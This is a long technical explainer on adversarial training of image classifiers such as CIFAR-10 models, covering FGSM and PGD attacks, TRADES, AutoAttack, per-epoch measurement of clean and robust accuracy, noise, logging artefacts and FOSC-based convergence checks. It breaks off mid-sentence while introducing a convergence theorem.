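# Clean and robust accuracy curves during adversarial training: how to measure them and what they show about convergence

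## Adversarial training and the accuracy curves it produces

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually an image classifier, to resist deliberate tampering with its inputs. An attack algorithm alters the training images to cause errors, and the classifier trains on the altered images with their correct labels. Researchers track the run by plotting clean and robust accuracy after each pass through the data. Clean accuracy, which many papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under attack.

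### Adversarial examples and threat models

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue intensity at each pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. If someone changes each number in a picture of a frog by at most 8, keeping it between 0 and 255, a person still sees a frog. If the classifier answers "deer", the changed picture is an adversarial example. The limits on the changes are the threat model.

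Papers usually rescale pixel intensities to run from 0 to 1, so the limit of 8 becomes 8/255. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the permitted images around an original $x$ as all $z$ in $[0,1]^d$ with $\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits the largest change to any single intensity. The other common choice, $\ell_2$, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

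In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used linear models to explain why such small changes matter. If a model multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$, and an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$. For the frog, that is 8/255 times 3,072, or about 96 times the size of an average weight, although no single intensity has moved much. They hypothesized that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. In their best-known demonstration, changing intensities by about one level made GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time, classify a panda as a gibbon.

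### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and a loss $L$ that is small when the network gives the right label a high probability, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

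The inner maximisation is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that maximises the loss on each image. The outer minimisation is the training, which holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. In practice, the program attacks a small batch of images, takes one gradient step on the weights, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights, so the training data keep changing as the network does.

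Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, partly justifies this alternation. It implies that the loss gradient at an exact solution of the inner problem gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's conditions fail here, because common network components are not continuously differentiable and the attack finds only approximate maxima. They relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

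### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves the inner problem with a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

For the frog picture, the program first computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the picture, which gives a slope for each of the 3,072 intensities. A positive slope means that raising the intensity slightly would raise the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of each slope and moves every intensity by the full 8 levels in one step, so 120 becomes 128 if the slope is positive and 112 if it is negative. The program then clips the results to between 0 and 255. If the loss were linear across the permitted region, no other attack within that region could raise it more.

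In a deep network the loss curves, and the slopes at the original picture can mislead. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several small steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any intensity outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. PGD-$k$ means PGD with $k$ steps. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels from a random starting point inside the 8-level limit. An intensity of 120 might start at 117 and reach 127 after five steps. The sixth step would take it to 129, but the projection puts it back at 128. If its slope changes sign between steps, later steps move the intensity the other way, which FGSM cannot do.

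One of their networks classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With the same weights, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Because robust accuracy varies this much with the attack, a figure reported without the attack's name means very little.

Each extra attack step lengthens training because it needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained on CIFAR-10 under the same settings with both attacks, which took about 2,000 seconds with FGSM and about 7,000 with PGD. FGSM training is faster but risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

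### TRADES and AutoAttack

The objective above contains no term for unaltered images. TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, puts one in:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big) \Big].$$

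The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's output under attack, whether or not the output was right, and $D$ measures that change. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes $D$ as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. When they raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7% and robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Two TRADES runs can therefore level off at very different accuracies just because they use different values of $\beta$.

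AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built for testing finished models, combines four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which only queries the network's outputs. It is too slow to run after every epoch, so researchers generally use it only for final scores.

### The two accuracies and the gap between them

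Let $\hat y_\theta(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for $x$, let $A(x_i)$ be the picture that an attack $A$ makes out of $x_i$, and let $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. On a test set of $n$ images,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_\theta(x_i)=y_i\big], \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}^{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_\theta(A(x_i))=y_i\big].$$

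True robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains under the best possible attack in the threat model. Nobody can compute it for a large network, and a real attack may miss some errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

The clean-robust gap is the difference $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}$. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for two classes and the best possible attack, it equals the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, where a permitted change can push them across. With the best possible attack, the gap cannot be negative, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged.

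*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the scores of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The last column is the difference between the two means.

| Dataset and threat model | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 34.05 |
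| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 15.43 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 34.49 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 26.43 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, well above the average. The attack still makes it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

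### Four curves and the vocabulary of a run

Clean and robust accuracy can each be measured on the training images and the test images, which gives four curves: clean training, robust training, clean test and robust test. The second gap to watch is the training-test gap in robust accuracy, measured with the same attack on both sets. When it is wide, the network resists attacks on images it has trained on much better than attacks on new ones. In robust overfitting, this gap widens late in training while robust test accuracy falls.

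The horizontal axis counts epochs, which are full passes through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 391 weight updates with batches of 128. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during the run. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and learning-rate decay lowers it during training, either smoothly or in sudden drops. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, dropped it at epochs 100 and 150, and such drops leave visible kinks in the curves.

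A validation set is a group of images that the researcher holds out from the training set before training and uses for decisions such as when to stop, so that the test set doesn't influence those decisions. Pan and Yao hold out 1,000 images for CIFAR-10.

Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights $\bar\theta$ beside the ones in training and moves it a little after each update:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

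This is an exponential moving average, hence the abbreviation EMA. Pan and Yao use a decay rate $\tau$ of 0.9995. If the average moves after every batch, it reaches back over roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10. Evaluating $\bar\theta$ in place of $\theta$ gives different curves from the same run, so a plot needs to state which set of weights it shows. In their CIFAR-10 results, PGD training scores 85.35% clean and 44.33% under AutoAttack without averaging, against 82.36% and 50.49% with it. (They also describe label smoothing, which softens the training labels, as common to all methods, and it is not quite clear that the plain version had it. Averaging may not deserve all the credit.)

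Most of the evidence comes from a few datasets. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. ImageNet has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version with 200 classes. The usual networks are ResNet-18, a fairly small network with 18 layers, and Wide ResNets, which have many more channels per layer. A Wide ResNet-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic width.

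### What an ordinary run looks like, and why people plot both curves

In a typical adversarial training run on CIFAR-10, clean and robust test accuracy both rise quickly over the first epochs and then more slowly. Robust accuracy is well below clean accuracy from early on. The training curves stay fairly close to the test curves at this stage, and the overall pattern resembles that of standard training. With a stepwise schedule, robust test accuracy then jumps shortly after the first drop in the learning rate.

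Tracking a model's performance under attack alongside its clean performance goes back at least to Goodfellow and colleagues. When they trained a network on the MNIST handwritten digits, its error on clean validation images became very flat, but its error on attacked validation images did not. They therefore used the attacked error to decide when to stop training. The resulting networks averaged 99.2% clean test accuracy, matching the best published result for that version of the task. They used FGSM, a weak attack by later standards, but their observation that one curve can flatten while the other is still changing has held up.

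Either curve alone can mislead. After ordinary training, an MNIST network built by Mądry and colleagues reached 99.2% accuracy on clean digits but only 6.4% under FGSM, a failure that no clean curve would reveal. They also found that networks with too little capacity, when trained against PGD, learned to predict one fixed class for every image. Attacks can't change such a network's predictions. With ten equally common classes, its clean and robust accuracy would both be 10%, so a small gap between the curves is a good sign only when clean accuracy is high.

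The clean curve also reflects the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related architecture and found a mean loss of 7.59 points of clean accuracy under the 8/255 limit. A clean curve that flattens in the high eighties is therefore normal for this kind of training and does not by itself show that the run ended too soon.

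People plot these curves mostly for practical reasons. They want to know whether the run has converged or more epochs would still improve robustness, and whether the network is losing clean accuracy as it becomes more robust. They also want to know whether a high robust accuracy reflects real resistance or an attack that no longer finds the network's errors. Finally, they need to choose which checkpoint to keep. Rice and colleagues ended their paper by urging researchers to analyse their learning curves and to use validation sets when selecting a model.

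## How the two accuracies are measured at each epoch

Each point on an accuracy curve comes from testing the network at the end of one epoch. The result depends on the images, the attack and the copy of the weights used. The FastAT benchmark is a good model for these tests because Pan and Yao built it to compare training methods under identical conditions. They train each network for 100 epochs, test it with PGD-10 on held-out images after every epoch, and run AutoAttack only at the end. They repeat each run with three random seeds and report the mean and standard deviation.

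### The procedure

On CIFAR-10, the whole measurement goes as follows.

1. Before training, set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images at random and train on the other 49,000. Leave the 10,000 test images alone.
2. At the end of each epoch, stop updating the weights and switch the network to evaluation mode.
3. Measure clean accuracy on the 1,000 held-out images, without the random crops and flips of training.
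4. Measure robust accuracy on the same images with PGD-10, from a random start inside the 8/255 limit.
5. If the run keeps averaged weights, repeat both measurements on them and log the results as separate curves.
6. Switch back to training mode and carry on.
7. After the last epoch, choose a checkpoint from the validation scores and run AutoAttack on it, using all 10,000 test images.
8. Repeat the whole run with at least two more seeds.

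Many published curves, including those of Rice and colleagues, show accuracy on the test images instead. The test set has ten times as many images, so the curve is steadier. This is fine as long as nobody uses the curve to make decisions about the run.

Evaluation mode matters because ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network by their mean and variance. In training mode, the mean and variance come from the current batch, so the output for one picture depends on the other pictures in the batch. In evaluation mode, batch normalisation uses averages recorded during training, so the output depends only on the picture itself. The attack must also run in evaluation mode, or it searches for errors in a slightly different network from the one the researcher scores. Forgetting to switch modes also contaminates the recorded averages, because every forward pass in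 training mode updates them.

Papers differ in whether the model is in training or evaluation mode when they compute attacks inside the training loop. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that TRADES used evaluation mode and Rice and colleagues used training mode. Across six architectures, evaluation mode gave 0.9 to 1.9 points more clean accuracy than training mode and changed PGD-10 accuracy by less than 0.6 points. This choice alone may therefore explain a one-point gap between two clean accuracy curves.

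Pang and colleagues use attack steps of 2/255, so ten steps can move an intensity by up to 20/255. The permitted range is 16/255 wide, so ten steps are enough to cross it from any starting point. Three steps from the unaltered image reach 6/255 at most, short of the 8/255 limit. Pang and colleagues run the attack from five random starts and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after all five. Extra restarts can lower robust accuracy but not raise it, and five starts take five times as much computation as one.

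The choice of loss for the attack to raise is easier to overlook. Most PGD code uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss. If $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the probability it gives that class, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the network is almost certain of the right class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero. In finite-precision arithmetic it can become exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. On a published CIFAR-10 model, Croce and Hein measured 79.67% accuracy under their improved PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.22% under their full AutoAttack.

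The margin loss, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, is less prone to this fault and is positive exactly when the network is wrong. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models. With the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss. If a network grows more confident during training, its cross-entropy PGD curve can rise for that reason alone. A second PGD curve, computed with the margin loss on the same images, takes no more compute than the first and helps expose the problem.

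### Why a finite attack gives an upper bound

For each test image $x_i$, let $r_i = 1$ if the network correctly classifies every picture that the threat model permits, and 0 otherwise. Let $a_i = 1$ if it correctly classifies the one picture $A(x_i)$ that the attack returns, and 0 otherwise. The average of the $r_i$ is the true robust accuracy on these images, and the average of the $a_i$ is the measured one. Since $A(x_i)$ is a permitted picture, $r_i = 1$ implies $a_i = 1$. Therefore $r_i \le a_i$ for every image, and averaging over the images gives

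$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}} \le \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}^{A}.$$

The difference between the two sides is the share of images for which an error exists and the attack misses it. If $m_A$ stands for that share, the change in the curve from one epoch to another is

$$\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{rob}}^{A} = \Delta \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{true}} + \Delta m_A .$$

The attack's settings stay the same throughout the run, but as the network changes, its errors may become harder for the attack to find. A five-point rise in measured robust accuracy can mean that the network has become more robust, or that the same ten-step attack now misses errors in five more images out of every hundred.

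Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) made this argument in terms of the loss in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and called the difference the model's obscurity to the adversary. This difference can be very large. One defence they examined cleans ImageNet pictures with a second network before classifying them. Its accuracy was 75% under an attack designed for the undefended classifier, and 0% when they ran PGD on the two networks together.

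Adversarial training did much better. Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measured 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under a method that uses no gradients. Only 0.2% of the images were misclassified under the gradient-free method but not under PGD. Uesato and colleagues were right to call this far from conclusive, since Croce and Hein later lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Still, a gap of three points is modest and suggests that PGD finds most of the errors in a network trained against it.

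Robust accuracy measured with only a few attack steps is less reliable for networks trained against a single-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) retrained one such network under the FastAT protocol and tested it at short intervals. During a collapse in robustness, its accuracy rose to 86% under PGD-3 but failed under PGD-10. This was the highest PGD-3 accuracy of the run, so the PGD-3 curve alone would have hidden the collapse.

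AutoAttack, too, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-100 model with 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest on the leaderboard for that dataset. An attack adapted to an unusual component of the model cut this to 42.25%, and the leaderboard ranks the model second.

### How far apart the attacks are

Pan and Yao's final tests show how much a PGD-10 curve overstates a network's robust accuracy. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for two forms of PGD training and three single-step methods (LIET, SSAT and ELLE), as means and standard deviations over three seeds. The last column is the difference between the means.

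| Training method | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | PGD-10 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.35 ± 0.18 | 46.31 ± 0.10 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 4.02 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05 ± 0.34 | 54.17 ± 0.17 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 4.56 |
| LIET | 56.69 ± 0.18 | 55.97 ± 0.19 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 6.70 |
| SSAT | 52.40 ± 0.45 | 51.46 ± 0.57 | 38.33 ± 1.55 | 14.07 |
| ELLE | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 18.28 |

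Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 lowers robust accuracy by about one to four points. Moving from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowers it by another 2 to 15 points, so adding steps to the same attack is a poor substitute for using a different one. The ranking of training methods also changes with the attack. LIET beats PGD with weight averaging by 1.6 points under PGD-10 but loses to it by half a point under AutoAttack.

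ELLE's mean accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27, roughly what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give, so the mean describes none of the runs. By the same reasoning, the three runs are within about six points of each other under PGD-10. PGD-10 therefore appears to have overstated robustness by more than 40 points in one run and by only a few in the other two. Pan and Yao also used another strong attack, CR, which gave accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's for every other method on CIFAR-10. For ELLE, accuracy under CR was 39.77%, seven points higher than under AutoAttack.

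The gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy varies, both in the ELLE runs and in ordinary PGD training, so subtracting five points from every PGD-10 curve does not reliably give AutoAttack accuracy. When Pang and colleagues ended the training attack early on images it had already broken, PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than a point compared with normal training, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by about 2 to 2.5 points. The practical approach is to use PGD-10 for the shape of the curve and run a stronger attack on a few saved checkpoints, especially at interesting points on the curve.

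One of Pan's runs gives a further reason for such spot checks, because the validation curve did not show the drop in robust accuracy measured on the test images. PGD-10 accuracy on the 1,000 validation images stayed at 59.2% to the end of training, while PGD-50 accuracy on the test images fell to 25.6%. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution, but this is doubtful because the network never trained on the validation images. The two measurements also used different attacks, which may account for part of the difference.

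### What the measurements cost

The natural unit of compute is one forward and backward pass of one image through the network. PGD-10 training needs ten of these passes per image for the attack and one for the weight update. With 49,000 training images, an epoch takes $49{,}000 \times 11 = 539{,}000$ passes. FGSM training needs one pass per image for the attack and one for the update, so an epoch takes 98,000. The table compares some possible checks with these totals. It leaves out the forward passes used to score the clean and attacked images, which add little compute.

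| Check after each epoch | Passes | Added to PGD-10 training | Added to FGSM training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 on 1,000 images | 10,000 | 2% | 10% |
| PGD-20 on 1,000 images | 20,000 | 4% | 20% |
| PGD-10 on 10,000 images | 100,000 | 19% | 102% |
| PGD-20 on 10,000 images | 200,000 | 37% | 204% |

The small check adds almost no time to PGD training. In FGSM training, computing a PGD-20 curve on the full test set takes twice as long as the training itself, which eliminates the speed advantage that led people to choose FGSM. But a reliable robust curve matters most for single-step methods like FGSM.

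AutoAttack requires far more computation, and one evaluation can take as much as a 100-epoch FGSM training run. An image that survives it has been through 100 iterations of one version of PGD, 900 of the other (100 for each of nine wrong classes), 900 of FAB and 5,000 queries from Square Attack. If half of the 10,000 test images survive, the gradient-based iterations on those images alone require at least 9.5 million passes, equal to about 18 epochs of PGD-10 training or 97 epochs of FGSM training.

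A sensible compromise is to run PGD-10 on 1,000 images after every epoch and PGD-20 on 10,000 images after every tenth epoch. The larger check adds about 4% to the compute for PGD training and 20% to the compute for FGSM training. Single-step runs also need some tests within each epoch, because robust accuracy can collapse within 75 batches.

### How much of a wiggle is noise

With $n$ images and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error from the choice of images is

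$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. So a robust accuracy of 50% on 1,000 validation images is compatible with about 47% to 53% on a very large set of similar images. Pan and Yao hold out 2,000 images for Tiny-ImageNet, which gives a standard error of about 1 point at 25% accuracy.

Two epochs of the same run are a different matter, because the same images appear in both tests. An unusually hard validation set lowers the whole curve and leaves its shape much as it was. For a change between epochs, only the images whose outcome differs count. Let $b$ be the share that the network got right under attack at the earlier epoch and gets wrong at the later one, and $c$ the share that went the other way. Accuracy changes by $c-b$, with standard error

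$$\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)-(c-b)^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{b+c}{n}} .$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images change outcome between two epochs, 60 from correct to incorrect and 40 from incorrect to correct. Accuracy falls by 2 points, with a paired standard error of 1.0 point. Treating the two epochs as independent samples would give a standard error of 2.2 points, making the fall look like noise. With 10,000 images and the same 10% changing outcome, the paired standard error is 0.3 points. This calculation requires logging the outcome for each image, which takes 1,000 bits per epoch for 1,000 images.

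These formulas account only for variation in which images are in the set. The attack's random start adds more, since the attack may succeed on an image near the decision boundary from one starting point but not another. Repeating the attack several times on one checkpoint shows how large this effect is. Pan removed it from comparisons between checkpoints by fixing the attack's random seed, so that each image received the same starting perturbation every time. This makes the curve steadier, although it still depends on one particular draw of starting points.

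The network itself also changes between epochs. Rice and colleagues averaged PGD-10 test accuracy over the last five epochs of their runs and reported the spread. For CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit it was 48.6% ± 0.41, a variation that would be hard to detect with 1,000 images. For ImageNet it was 14.5% ± 8.87. With variation that large, the accuracy at the final epoch depends largely on chance, and using more test images would not help.

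Results also vary between training runs, and more testing on a single run can't reveal that variation. The AutoAttack scores of Pan and Yao's three seeds have a standard deviation of 0.15 points for PGD with weight averaging and 5.33 points for FGSM-RS, a single-step method with a random start. One failure among three seeds is enough to show that a method is unstable, but three successes are weak evidence that it is stable. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. For three runs, the same calculation gives 63%. Plotting each seed as its own line also helps, because averaging two healthy runs with one collapsed run produces a curve that matches none of them.

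### Artefacts of logging

The training accuracy that programs usually print for each epoch is not comparable with the test accuracy. The program measures it batch by batch while the weights are changing, so with 49,000 images in batches of 128, the result is an average over 383 versions of the network. The images are randomly cropped and flipped, and batch normalisation is in training mode. The attack is the one used for training, so in FGSM training the printed robust accuracy is accuracy under FGSM.

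The change in weights during an epoch can, even on its own, make the printed training accuracy misleading. If accuracy climbs steadily from 20% to 40% during the first epoch, the program prints the average, about 30%, while a test at the end of the epoch gives 40%, even if the network does equally well on training and test images. To measure the training-test gap in robust accuracy meaningfully, the researcher needs to test a fixed sample of training images, say 1,000, at the end of each epoch, exactly as in steps 2 to 4. For PGD-10 training, this adds another 2% to the computation.

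Smoothing the curves can also hide a sudden collapse. In an FGSM run that Pan describes, validation accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. A five-epoch moving average would spread this drop over five epochs, at about 9 points per epoch, and a reader might mistake it for a gradual decline with a different cause. If a plot includes a smoothed line, the raw points should stay visible behind it.

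Evaluating only the averaged weights can completely hide a collapse in robust accuracy. When Pan tested both the raw and averaged weights during a collapse, the raw weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while the averaged weights' accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%.

The means and variances that batch normalisation records belong to a particular set of weights, and averaging the weights does not update them. Pan reports that averaged weights with stale statistics score at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The fix is to recompute the statistics before testing by passing some training images through the averaged network; Pan used 4,096. Plotting clean accuracy makes the fault easy to recognise, because clean accuracy drops to chance along with robust accuracy, whereas it rose from 73% to 80% in the collapse that Pan tracked.

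Measuring robust accuracy can change the training run. PGD's random start draws random numbers, and if they come from the generator that training also uses, every later batch and perturbation changes. The same seed then gives different runs with and without the extra tests. Pan found that adding tests between batches changed which seeds collapsed. Using a separate random generator for the tests prevents this.

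## What convergence means here, and what a plateau does and does not show

In adversarial training, convergence can mean any of four things:

1. The attack has found a picture close to the worst one that the threat model permits.
2. The average loss on attacked training images has stopped falling.
3. Further updates barely change the weights.
4. The clean and robust test curves are flat.

Any of these can hold while another fails. Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The training error levelled off, but robust test accuracy still varied by almost 10 points across checkpoints.

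The test curve can also be flat while the weights keep changing. At a constant learning rate, each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, so they never settle. The curve stays level as long as the network starts getting as many images right as it starts getting wrong. If the schedule takes the learning rate to zero, the weights stop changing whether or not the loss could fall further.

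A flat robust accuracy curve doesn't guarantee that the attack still works. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes an unstable run in which PGD-10 validation accuracy changed only slightly while the attack stopped converging.

### Measuring whether the attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a separate number for the attack, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let $x^0$ be the original picture, $x^k$ the attacked picture after $k$ steps, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture at $x^k$. Then

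$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle x - x^k,\, g\rangle = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, g\rangle .$$

The middle expression is the most that the loss could still rise inside the permitted region if the slopes stayed as they are at $x^k$. The expression on the right follows because the limit applies to each intensity separately. The best move takes every intensity to its limit in the uphill direction, which contributes $\epsilon|g_i|$ for intensity $i$, and the second term subtracts what the attack has already gained. FOSC is never negative, and it is zero when every intensity either has a slope of zero or is already at its limit in the uphill direction.

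Suppose the image has a single intensity value of 120, which can change by up to 8 levels in either direction. Let $u$ be the change, and let the loss be $1 + 0.1u - 0.01u^2$, which peaks at $u = 5$. The slope is $0.1 - 0.02u$, and FOSC is 8 times the absolute value of the slope, minus $u$ times the slope.

| Intensity | Shift $u$ | Loss | Slope | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
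| 122 | 2 | 1.16 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 124 | 4 | 1.24 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 125 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 126 | 6 | 1.24 | −0.02 | 0.28 |

PGD with steps of 2 levels moves from 120 to 122, 124 and 126. The slope at 126 is negative, so the next step returns to 124, and the attack then alternates between 124 and 126. It never reaches the peak at 125, which steps of 1 level would find.

If the loss were $1 + 0.02u$ instead, PGD would finish at 128. The slope there is still 0.02, but FOSC is $8 \times 0.02 - 8 \times 0.02 = 0$, because the attack has already moved the full 8 allowed and can't raise the loss further. The size of the gradient alone would wrongly suggest that the attack had stopped early.

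(The closed form ignores the 0-to-255 range of intensities. An intensity of 252 can rise by only 3 levels, so for very dark or very bright pixels FOSC can be positive when no permitted move is left. Using each intensity's own range in the maximum fixes this.)

The loss in the table has one peak, so its FOSC is always at least as large as the shortfall from the peak. This isn't guaranteed for a real network. An attack that has reached the top of a small peak has a FOSC of zero even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere in the permitted region. FOSC also scales with the gradient, so when a very confident network's gradient vanishes, FOSC is close to zero even if the attack has hardly started. So although a high FOSC is good evidence that the attack has stopped short, a low FOSC is weaker evidence that it has found the worst picture.

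Within those limits, FOSC tracks the strength of an attack. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, attacked the test images with PGD-10 and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. They also trained networks against 20-step attacks, varying the step size between networks. Steps of a half or a quarter of the perturbation limit gave the most robust networks, and in those runs FOSC was most concentrated near zero. The distribution of the training loss was almost the same for every step size, so it could not be used to predict which networks would be more robust.

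### Attack convergence early and late in training

Wang and colleagues then compared epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run. FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at the other two, whose distributions overlapped. So the attack converged best early in training and worse later, when convergence mattered for robustness. They took this as a sign that strong attacks are wasted or even harmful early in training.

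To test the idea, they trained with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards. This improved both final robustness and the convergence of the later PGD attacks. The share of attacked images with FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to above 35%. They also built a training method that stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, and lowers that threshold to zero over the run. On the 8-layer network, this method raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 40.02% to 42.40% and clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17%. On a Wide ResNet, PGD-20 accuracy was 48.70%, against 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but clean accuracy was about 2 points lower.

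The explanation is less certain than the measurements. A network at epoch 10 may respond only weakly to its input, and small gradients lower FOSC however well the attack has searched. Pang and colleagues later weakened the early attacks in another way and found no benefit. They raised the perturbation limit from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, and AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 was between 48.17% and 48.48%, against 48.51% without the warm-up. Shrinking the limit differs from stopping the attack early, but if easy examples at the start were generally valuable, it should have brought some benefit.

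### What the convergence theorems assume

Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem for their method. Let $L_S$ be the worst-case training loss, $T$ the number of weight updates, and $\delta$ the largest FOSC that the attack leaves on any image. Then

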